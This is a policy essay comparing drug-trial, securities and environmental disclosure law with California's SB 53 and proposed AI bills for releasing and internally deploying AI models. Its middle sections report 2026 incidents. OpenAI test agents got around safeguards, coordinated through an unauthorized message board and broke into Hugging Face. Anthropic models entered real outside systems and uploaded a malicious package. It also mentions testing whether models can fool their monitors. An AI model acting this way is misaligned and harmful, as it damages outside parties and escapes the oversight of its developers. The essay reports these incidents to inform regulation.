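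The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether section 5's limits on truthful securities offers are constitutional. The opinion usually cited to support them, *Ohralik* (1978), concerned lawyers soliciting clients and mentioned only in passing that government may regulate the exchange of information about securities. Since then, the Court has become more protective of advertisers.

A related objection is that these rules are prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes outright bans on publication from licensing schemes, and argues that a licensing scheme can survive if it has clear standards and prompt decisions, allows appeals to a court, and requires the government to justify a refusal. Section 5 arguably restrains speech less than a license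 does, because a company can end the strictest period itself by filing. *Central Hudson* also left open whether the presumption against prior restraints applies to advertising.

### What AI developers may say before release

None of the AI release laws bans promoting a model before its transparency report is published. A developer can announce a model in March, publish charts of its benchmark scores, demonstrate it to journalists and release it in April. The report is not due until the release, so for a month the public may have only the results the developer chose to publish.

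SB 53 does regulate some statements directly. According to the text in AGORA's archive, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

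This ban applies at any time, not only to the transparency report. If a chief executive says at a launch event that tests found no serious risk of help with biological weapons, when the company's tests did find one, the statement could break the law weeks before any report is due. But the ban does not require the company to mention the tests. General consumer law may cover an inflated coding score, but this ban does not unless the score misleads people about catastrophic risk. A benchmark chart with true but selective results is probably lawful under SB 53.

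The ban on false statements looks fairly safe in court when it covers sales claims, since misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. But an executive's essay about whether AI could cause human extinction is closer to political speech, and Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The good-faith exception probably protects most sincere predictions from punishment anyway.

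A quiet period for AI models could help customers who sign contracts or build products based on an announcement. It might also protect the developer's own judgment, since an alarming test result is much more awkward to act on once the company has publicly promised a release date. But it would do little against catastrophic misuse, because an early announcement does not give attackers access to the model.

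A ban on promotion before disclosure could make the public less safe. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. An early announcement would give companies time to repair their systems, but it would also advertise the model. A ban would therefore need something like the FDA's exception for scientific exchange, and officials would have to separate warnings from marketing even though, in this industry, the same statement is often both.

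Anthropic's share offering shows how differently the law treats announcements about an offering and advertising to customers. When the company announced its confidential draft registration statement in June, it said little more than that the offering would depend on market conditions, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. Its later registration statement contained over 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported. Throughout the quiet period, the 2005 safe harbor allowed the company to keep advertising Claude to customers without including any of those disclosures.

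A total ban on promoting models before their safety reports are published would probably fail in court. It would single out certain speakers and a certain subject, as Vermont's law did. The comparison with unapproved drugs is also weak, because a developer may lawfully release its model as soon as it publishes the report, without anyone's approval. The ban would be easier to defend if the state also required a waiting period or approval, because the developer would then be promoting a model it could not yet lawfully supply.

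Restricting a model's release may be legally easier than restricting its promotion. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because they are instructions to a machine, and that courts would probably accept a properly designed approval scheme even if it did. A launch announcement is human speech, so the argument about weights does not support a ban on promotion.

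A rule modeled on the free writing prospectus would be more likely to succeed than a ban. A developer could announce a model whenever it liked, but if it published performance claims, it would have to publish its safety results and the main limitations of its tests at the same time. Courts generally accept requirements to add factual information to advertising more readily than bans on speech. The rule would need an exception for urgent security warnings, and developers would no doubt test how much they could hint at without making a "performance claim". It would still close the disclosure gap between announcement and deployment, and a developer that wanted to publish performance claims earlier could finish its safety report earlier.

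## 1963: disclosure before the first human trial, and internal use of AI

Until 1963, a US drug company could give an unapproved drug to thousands of people without telling the FDA, provided it described this as research. The 1938 drug law required an application before sale but exempted drugs that companies sent to qualified experts for investigation. To use the exemption, a company had to label the drug as investigational and collect a signed statement from each doctor.

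The drug company Richardson-Merrell used this exemption for thalidomide. It applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete. Meanwhile, the company distributed about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. It told its sales staff to assure doctors that they did not have to report their results. When the FDA tried to recover the tablets in 1962, it found that many doctors had not recorded who took them.

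At least 17 children were born in the United States with defects caused by thalidomide, though some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey's refusal to clear the drug for sale prevented a far larger disaster but could not protect patients who were given it experimentally.

### What the FDA requires before a trial

The 1962 amendments strengthened the FDA's authority over drug trials, and its new regulations took effect in February 1963. The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company, must now file an IND before giving an unapproved drug to anyone. The file contains:

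- the results of animal and laboratory tests;
- the drug's composition and how the sponsor makes it;
- a protocol for the planned trial, which sets out who may take part, the doses and how doctors will watch for harm;
- any earlier experience of the drug in people, including abroad;
- a brochure that tells the trial's doctors about the drug's known effects and risks.

At first, a sponsor could begin a trial as soon as it filed. The FDA added the 30-day wait around 1970. If the agency has concerns during that time, it can impose a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial from starting. It can also halt a trial already under way. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified doctors, a misleading brochure, and too little information to judge the risk. A hold lasts until the FDA lifts it. In effect, sponsors need permission only for the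 trials that worry the FDA, and can start the rest after the 30-day wait.

Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser (2016) examined a year of applications to the FDA's drug center and found that the agency had put about 9% on hold. That figure does not measure how many injuries the holds prevented, and it excludes trials that companies redesigned or abandoned because they expected an objection.

One IND can cover a drug's whole testing program, which normally has three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which doses cause side effects. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease to test whether it works. In phase 3, they give it to as many as several thousand patients to weigh its benefits against its risks. The sponsor must file each new protocol before starting it, and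 an independent ethics committee must approve it, but there is no second 30-day wait.

Disclosure continues throughout the trials. If the drug may have caused a serious reaction that the brochure did not lead doctors to expect, the sponsor must tell the FDA and the trial's doctors within 15 days of determining that the case qualifies. If such a reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from first learning of it. The sponsor must also report on the program's progress every year.

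### Who learns about a trial

Almost all of this information goes to the FDA in confidence. The agency will not confirm that an IND exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. The other main audience is the participants, whose doctors must explain the foreseeable risks and the alternatives and obtain consent. Participants may leave at any time. The 1962 amendments let doctors skip consent if they thought it unfeasible or against the patient's interests, an exception the FDA later narrowed.

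The public had to wait much longer. Congress ordered a public registry of trials in 1997, but only for serious or life-threatening diseases, and many companies ignored it. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavorable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The FDA had received the results, but doctors who prescribed the drug to children had mostly seen only the one study the company published. That year, leading medical journals announced that they would not publish unregistered trials.

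Congress widened the registration duty in 2007, but sponsors may still register a trial up to 21 days after the first participant enrolls, and phase 1 trials are exempt. The public is therefore least likely to hear about the earliest and least predictable experiments on people. Confidential disclosure worked well enough for deciding whether a trial could begin, but did little for doctors who needed to know what the trials had found.

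### Internal use under SB 53

California has a separate rule for internal deployment. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

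This disclosure is about as confidential as an IND, but it comes later and has much less force. A developer may start using a new model in January and first tell the state about the risks in April. The statute does not let the office stop the use, or even approve the developer's chosen schedule.

SB 53 requires a large developer's published safety framework to describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". But the developer conducts this review itself, and the law does not define "extensively". The state may learn the result only from the next summary.

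SB 53 also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap. They focus on models that perform "privileged tasks", such as writing the developer's training code, generating training data or testing other models, and they include models that customers can also use. This seems sensible, because a model with access to the training system can sabotage it whether or not the model is also on sale.

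They recommend disclosures about capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal governance. Some of the most useful items would tell outsiders how closely people supervise the models:

- whether models typically work for seconds, hours or days without human direction;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether the developer has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

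Charnock and colleagues prefer that developers report this information separately every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Putting it in the system card for the next release would be convenient, but they point out that such a section might cover only how internal models helped to build the released model, and omit other uses such as continuing research. A developer that released nothing for a year would also have no occasion to report. Under their proposal, the public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details.

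Defining a significant change is the hard part. One option they discuss is to require an update whenever something invalidates the developer's safety case, its written argument that the use is safe enough. A large jump in capability would require a full report, while a quarter without major changes would require little more than confirmation that the old argument still holds. They acknowledge that significant changes may be frequent, that developers might rush the reports, and that the rule relies on developers to notice the changes themselves.

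Their argument against tying these reports to releases is strong, since the risks of internal use don't depend on when a model is released. But a quarterly report resembles an IND's annual report more than the IND itself. A regulator learns from it how an activity is going, possibly weeks after the activity began.

Their argument that developers will report honestly is less convincing. They concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. A record deters lying only if someone can later compare it with what happened, and few outsiders see how companies use their models internally. Their own examples better support inspection. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.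 METR has also examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies granted this access voluntarily.

Public reports could also have drawbacks. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors might speed up their own. A company that must publish whatever it finds may also investigate less thoroughly. Confidential reporting reduces both problems, but it keeps the information from the people at risk.

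### Harm during testing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, a statement by three state lawmakers, the agents got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the models adequately.

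Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

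SB 53 did not require a report to anyone before these tests, because testing a model is not deployment. Afterward, in the OpenAI case, the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can easily fall short of both thresholds.

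An IND-style rule might not have prevented the incidents either. If developers had to file before their staff started using a model for everyday work, they could still have run tests like these before filing, just as a drug company completes animal studies before it files. Animal studies put few outsiders at risk, but testing a model's hacking skills can endanger any computer the model can reach. The trigger for filing would need to be earlier for AI, perhaps the first test of a dangerous ability on a system that could connect to the internet.

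Even then, Anthropic would probably have described the tests as isolated in its file, since it did not know about the misconfiguration. A reviewer could have helped only by demanding proof that the connection was closed, such as a check by someone outside the team.

The IND's safety reports seem more useful here. If a developer had to report a break-in to a regulator within days, even when nobody was hurt, the regulator could warn other developers to check their own test systems. It could also put similar tests on hold until those checks were done.

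### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would give the state a role before internal use of AI. Both are still proposals, and the main part of the legislative session begins on 4 January 2027.

AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents. Her bill would expand the definition of an incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control cases and shorten the reporting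 deadline.

AB 1 would also cover more models by lowering the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems in repeated cycles, as a catastrophic risk. This second change matters most for internal use, because a developer can automate its research without releasing anything.

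SB 27, introduced by State Senator Josh Becker, targets such research more directly. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and building more capable models, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would also limit computing for AI research and make developers wait before using new models for that research.

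The delay may not be automatic. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the Office of Emergency Services could impose it only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. If so, SB 27 resembles the clinical hold without the 30-day wait, because a developer could start using a model internally at once unless the state intervened. To intervene in time, the state would need to know about a new model before staff began using it, and a monthly report could arrive too late.

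| | Drug trials (IND) | SB 53 | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | File with the FDA and wait 30 days | Developer's own review before extensive internal use | Developer must assess catastrophic risk | Possible delay before new models do AI research |
| During use | Safety reports within 15 or 7 days; annual reports | Confidential summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Monthly public reports on computing power |
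| Power to stop | Clinical hold | None in the internal-use rule | Emergency orders | State limits on computing and internal use |

Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that self-improving AI may be less than a year away and that risk is worth taking. The case for SB 27's broader limits depends heavily on that forecast, but the case for telling a regulator before a risky test doesn't, because the break-ins have already happened.

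### Consent, first doses and constant use

The people at risk in a drug trial are told about the dangers, can refuse to take part, and have doctors watching for harm. Hugging Face was not a participant in OpenAI's tests and had no chance to refuse. Consent from the developer's employees would not solve this, since most of the danger is to outsiders. Their lack of consent makes the regulator more important than in a drug trial, because nobody else can object on their behalf before the work begins.

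A drug trial also has an obvious starting point, the first dose. Internal use of a model has no clear equivalent, because a developer may use half-trained versions to write code or prepare data while training continues. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there are probably no natural moments for reporting on internal models. This may be too pessimistic, since they mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model for misaligned behavior before deploying it widely inside the company. At least one company could therefore identify a point to stop and check, although the wait was much shorter than the FDA's 30 days and the company was checking its own work.

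A law could define such moments by what the developer allows a model to do. For example, it could require a filing before the developer first gives a model unsupervised internet access, permission to change training code, or access to other models' weights. Someone at the company makes, or should make, each of these decisions. The rule would also resemble a phased drug trial, which exposes more people only as evidence accumulates.

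Requiring a new waiting period for every change to a model in continuous use would be impractical. A drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout its trials, whereas a developer may retrain a model every few days and run thousands of copies around the clock. Following the IND's treatment of new protocols, a developer could file once for a model and wait, then file amendments before granting it new powers, without waiting again unless the regulator ordered a hold. The developer would report ordinary retraining in the periodic report.

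The initial wait would still be a greater burden than it is for drugs, because newer models replace old ones so quickly. Developers also use internal models for safety research, so a blanket delay would hold up some of the work that makes the models safer. SB 27's narrower focus on the use of new models for AI research does not entirely avoid this problem, because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. A short wait before a model receives specific dangerous powers would be easier to justify, and staff could study the model in isolation in the meantime.

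## 1964 to 2023: continuing reports after a company has gone public

A prospectus describes a company when it sells its shares, but investors may trade those shares for decades afterward. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore requires companies to keep reporting after the sale. Most people who rely on these reports buy their shares from other investors, not from the company.

At first, only companies listed on a stock exchange had to file continuing reports. In 1936, Congress added companies that made a registered public offering. That still left out many companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange). The 1964 amendments extended the requirement to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, reduced to 500 two years later. These companies had to start reporting even if they never sold another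 share.

The thresholds rose in 2012, and a private company now generally has to report only once it has 2,000 shareholders, not counting most employees who received shares as pay. A very large AI developer can therefore go years without having to report.

### Calendar reports and event reports

Companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, within 60 to 90 days of the end of their financial year, depending on their size. The 10-K contains audited accounts and describes the business and its main risks. After each of the first three quarters, companies file a shorter Form 10-Q, with accounts that an outside accountant has reviewed but not audited. The risk section of a 10-Q only has to cover material changes since the 10-K.

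Companies must report some events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days, instead of waiting for the next quarterly report. These events include a bankruptcy, a major acquisition, the departure of a chief executive, and a finding that investors should no longer rely on earlier financial statements.

If an event is not on the list, a company can often keep quiet about it, even if investors would want to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court held that such talks can be material before the parties reach a deal, depending on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter. It added that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, so Basic could lawfully have declined to comment instead of falsely denying the talks.

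The Court went further in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a high-sulfur fuel that an international shipping rule was about to restrict, and shareholders argued that SEC rules required the company to discuss this in its periodic reports. The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over an omission under the SEC's main antifraud rule unless the omission made a statement misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information. Stock exchanges also tell listed companies to release important news promptly, though investors generally cannot enforce that in court.

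If Anthropic had not concluded until a month after its offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, no item on the 8-K list would clearly have required it to tell investors. Investors might not have learned this until the company's first annual report, which is due by 31 March 2027 if its financial year ends in December.

### What the 1964 extension was worth to shareholders

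The 1964 amendments offer better evidence on mandatory disclosure than the 1933 Act because they changed the rules for some companies while leaving them unchanged for others. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared over-the-counter companies with exchange-listed ones that already had to report. They matched the companies by size and the ratio of book value to market value, and adjusted returns for standard risk factors. They also separated the over-the-counter companies that had to change most from those already filing regular reports.

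Between when the amendments were first proposed and when they took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1% more than those of their listed counterparts. These companies' shares gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

The larger estimate covers a long period in which other news could have favored over-the-counter shares. The smaller one is harder to attribute to other news, because companies began to comply on different dates. Both suggest that shareholders expected the benefits of the new rules to exceed the costs. But some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders who had been exploiting outside shareholders, and the study could not determine how much. The amendments also regulated shareholder votes and insiders' trading, so the study does not isolate the value of regular reports, or of quarterly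 reports in particular.

Companies can also avoid a reporting duty by leaving the market it covers. In 1999, regulators required companies quoted on an electronic over-the-counter market to file with the SEC. In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found that most companies that had not been filing moved to a less regulated market. The shares of those that began to file became easier to trade.

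### The dispute over quarterly reports

The right interval between reports is not obvious, and the SEC has changed it several times. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), annual reports began in 1935 and event reports in 1936. Some companies had to report their sales quarterly from 1946 to 1953, and many had to file brief semiannual reports from 1955. The quarterly 10-Q replaced the semiannual reports in 1970, after an SEC review concluded that regular quarterly reports would be more useful than irregular event reports on Form 8-K.

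In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with one semiannual report. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that rigid rules prevent companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor, in which 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan. The count doesn't show that the opponents were right, but specialists have objected too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that four professors think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The plan was still a proposal in late November.

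Companies that chose the semiannual option would still file annual reports and 8-Ks, as the law firm Dorsey notes. But 8-Ks do not have to cover everything in a quarterly report. A company that slowly lost customers might have no single event to report, and investors could wait an extra three months to find out.

Another SEC proposal, which would let smaller companies leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, could affect AI disclosure more. The law professor Georgiev (2026) calculates that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed would qualify. The largest AI developers would probably still have to include risk factors, but many businesses that deploy AI could drop the section where they now warn about it.

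### The cyber-incident rule of 2023

In July 2023, the SEC (2023) adopted a rule that added cyberattacks to the 8-K list. A company must describe a material incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It must also explain in its annual 10-K how it manages cyber risks.

The four business days run from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the attack. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* notes that the company must make this decision "without unreasonable delay after discovery". The rule gives the company time to investigate, but also some control over its own deadline. The company reports any facts it lacked at first in an amended 8-K, which is also due within four business days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2023). A company that files late keeps its right to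 use a shorter form for later share sales.

Two provisions limit how much a report could help attackers. A company may omit technical details whose disclosure would impede its response, according to Department of Justice guidelines (2023). The Attorney General can also delay a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and a second up to 30 more, as the National Law Review explains, with a final 60 possible in an extraordinary national-security case.

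AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned in April that hackers claimed to have copied its records of customers' calls and texts. The records turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July. Those customers went almost three months without knowing that someone had their records, which is a drawback of the exception even if the delay was justified.

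Banks want the SEC to abolish the rule, and five financial trade associations asked it to do so in April 2026 (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Critics argue that a public report can attract more attackers before the company has repaired its systems, and that criminals use the deadline to pressure victims. In November 2023, before the duty to report had begun, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

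The rule would not cover many AI incidents because it concerns attacks on the reporting company's own systems. If a developer's model broke into another company's systems, the developer might not have to file anything. The victim might have to file an 8-K, assuming it was a public company and the damage was material.

### AI incidents in company filings

In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested how well securities filings cover harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and the results closely matched a human coder's on samples. For 1,901 incidents, they could check a company's filings from before and after.

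In half of these cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, neither Alphabet's previous filing nor its next one mentioned that type of risk.

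Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Companies that had already disclosed the relevant risk usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms. But the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

None of this shows that the companies broke the law, because they have to disclose only what matters to investors, and one bad chatbot answer hardly matters to Alphabet's shareholders. The method also favors the companies, because a vague warning written years earlier can count as disclosure. The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents in the databases than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

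The catastrophes that SB 53 covers differ from most of these incidents. An accident that killed 50 people would matter to any developer's shareholders, so a securities filing would probably mention it, though only after the deaths. Near misses are a bigger gap in securities reporting. A break-in during a test may cost the developer almost nothing and still show other developers that their own safeguards could fail. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that authorities could use fines to make harm to outsiders matter to investors. This might work for harm that the authorities can detect, but a near miss often becomes known only if the developer reports it.

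### How AI safety reports go out of date

A system card can become inaccurate even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose a developer releases a model in March that cannot browse the internet. In June, the developer adds a browser and relaxes a filter that had blocked too many legitimate questions, and by September hospitals are using the model in ways nobody tested. The developer could argue that it owes no new transparency report because the model itself has not changed.

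California does require some disclosure after release. Under the text that AGORA archived, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so the developer cannot extend them by taking longer to decide how important the incident is, though it may still dispute that the event qualifies. Amending the report after learning more is optional, whereas the SEC requires it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027.

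SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore relax a safeguard up to 30 days before telling the public.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether readers can tell what has changed in these frameworks. It compared successive versions commitment by commitment and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 30% of these changes entirely. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The study's headline figure of 64% combines the omitted changes with those mentioned only by subject, so it does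 not mean that developers hid two-thirds of their changes.

Across all twelve revisions, about 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where an account of the changes existed, it did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly through the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

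The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu was the only human coder, and the AI models that checked his work often disagreed about whether an account had described a change fully or only in part. Weakened commitments were still harder to spot in seven of the eight revisions, though a weaker commitment can be a sensible correction. Disclosure did not improve after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Readers could not fully identify 60% of changes before the law and 67% after, but eight revisions are too few to reveal its effect.

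Zhu argues that SB 53 requires the wrong document. It requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed, and a developer can write one without listing what changed. The EU Code requires a changelog, and the AI Office must receive each update within five business days, but a general description can satisfy the changelog requirement. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, which made 86 material changes.

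A permanent public archive would also help and cost very little. The SEC keeps every version of a registration statement online, which let Zinner trace how Anthropic revised its paragraph on AI-accelerated progress. SB 53 has no such archive, and Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a framework file with altered text under the same web address or version label.

### Choosing between a calendar, an event and the release

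Scheduled reports suit information that changes gradually, but news that someone could act on within days is better suited to a report triggered by the event. Facts that later events will not change need to appear only in the release report.

| Information | Suitable timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests on the released model, and who ran them | Release report | They describe the model at a fixed date |
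| Main uses, number of users and blocked attempts at misuse | Calendar | They change gradually, with no obvious day to report them |
| New tests of an old model with current tools and prompting methods | Calendar | Users may find abilities that the first tests missed |
| Theft of weights, a break-in or a widespread failure of safeguards | Event | Other developers and possible victims can protect themselves |
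| New tools, wider permissions or a weaker safeguard | Event, ideally before the change | The developer chooses the date and can report in advance |
| Material change to a safety framework | Event, with a list of changes | Readers may still be relying on the old version |

Periodic reports need not repeat the whole system card. Like a 10-Q, they could cover only material changes since the last full report. A fixed date would also make the developer look for changes that no single event had revealed. The 90-day reports on internal use that Charnock and colleagues propose could follow the same calendar.

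Periodic reports would reveal less about models with released weights, because the developer cannot see most of what people do with them. The developer could still run new tests and report new ways to remove the safeguards.

A rapid incident notice, like the IND's safety reports, could be short at first, and the developer could amend it as the facts became clear. The cyber rule's exception for technical details would suit a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, since a developer can disclose that a filter has failed without revealing how to defeat it. The developer should not decide when the deadline starts, because it has little reason to hurry when an incident harms only outsiders.

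No list of events that companies must report will be complete. The SEC added cyber incidents to Form 8-K only in 2023, long after large data breaches had become common, and AI developers will probably have accidents that no legislature thought to list. If developers must also disclose any other material change in risk in a periodic report, some of these accidents would be reported, though up to three months late.

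## 1970 to 2025: environmental review before an agency commits itself

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) ties the deadline for disclosure to an agency's decision, rather than to a sale, a human trial or an accident. The agency must finish its environmental impact statement before it chooses a project, even if construction would not start for years. The statement comes too late if officials have already made up their minds.

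This distinction matters for AI because companies usually choose release dates well in advance. Suppose a developer's executives decide in March to launch a model in June, and its safety team finishes the system card in May. The card would be on time under California's SB 53 but two months late by NEPA's standard.

### From notice of intent to record of decision

President Nixon signed NEPA on 1 January 1970. At first, no regulations explained the procedure and no agency had the power to enforce the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that the Act created, issued guidelines and then, in 1978, binding regulations. Until 2025, a full review normally went as follows:

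1. The agency published a notice of intent and asked the public what to study.
2. It published a draft EIS and accepted comments for at least 45 days.
3. It published a final EIS that responded to the comments.
4. It waited at least 30 days.
5. It issued a record of decision, which stated what it had chosen and why.

Critics had their best chance to change a project at the draft stage, when the agency could still redesign or drop it. The 30-day wait let them read the final statement before the agency made its decision. Agencies usually took longer than that. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median gap of 2.8 months between the final statement and the decision.

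An EIS must compare the proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. The current text of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also requires it to identify any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the proposal would involve. The state AI laws have no similar requirement, so a developer can describe the risks of releasing a model's weights without discussing whether it could have hosted the model instead or waited three months.

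Few federal actions get a full EIS. If an agency expects no significant effects, or does not know whether there will be any, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. It can usually skip both documents for a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that environmental assessments and categorical exclusions account for about 99% of reviews.

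### Too early to predict, too late to matter

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, lost the two cases that did most to establish when a review is due. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, examined Commission rules that postponed environmental review of some plants already under construction until the owner applied for an operating license. The court held that the Commission had to consider the environment at "every distinctive and comprehensive stage of the process". It reasoned that changing a finished plant would be so expensive that officials would probably tolerate the environmental damage instead.

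The other case concerned a technology that did not yet exist commercially. The Commission was developing the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. It agreed to study each test plant but argued that a study of the whole program would require a crystal ball. In the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), Judge J. Skelly Wright acknowledged the difficulty. A study at the start of research would be guesswork, while a study after the technology had proved itself would be accurate but useless, because the money already spent would push the country to use it. He listed four factors for choosing a time in between:

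- how likely the technology is to become commercially viable, and how soon;
- how much meaningful information exists about its effects and the alternatives;
- how far the program is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options;
- how severe the effects would be if the technology succeeded.

All four favored an immediate study. The government was spending more than $100 million a year on the program and admitted that this had slowed work on other reactor designs. The Commission expected the reactors to produce about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000. It had also sent Congress a cost-benefit analysis that extended past 2000 but left out the environmental costs. Wright reasoned that forecasts good enough to win funding could also be used for environmental planning.

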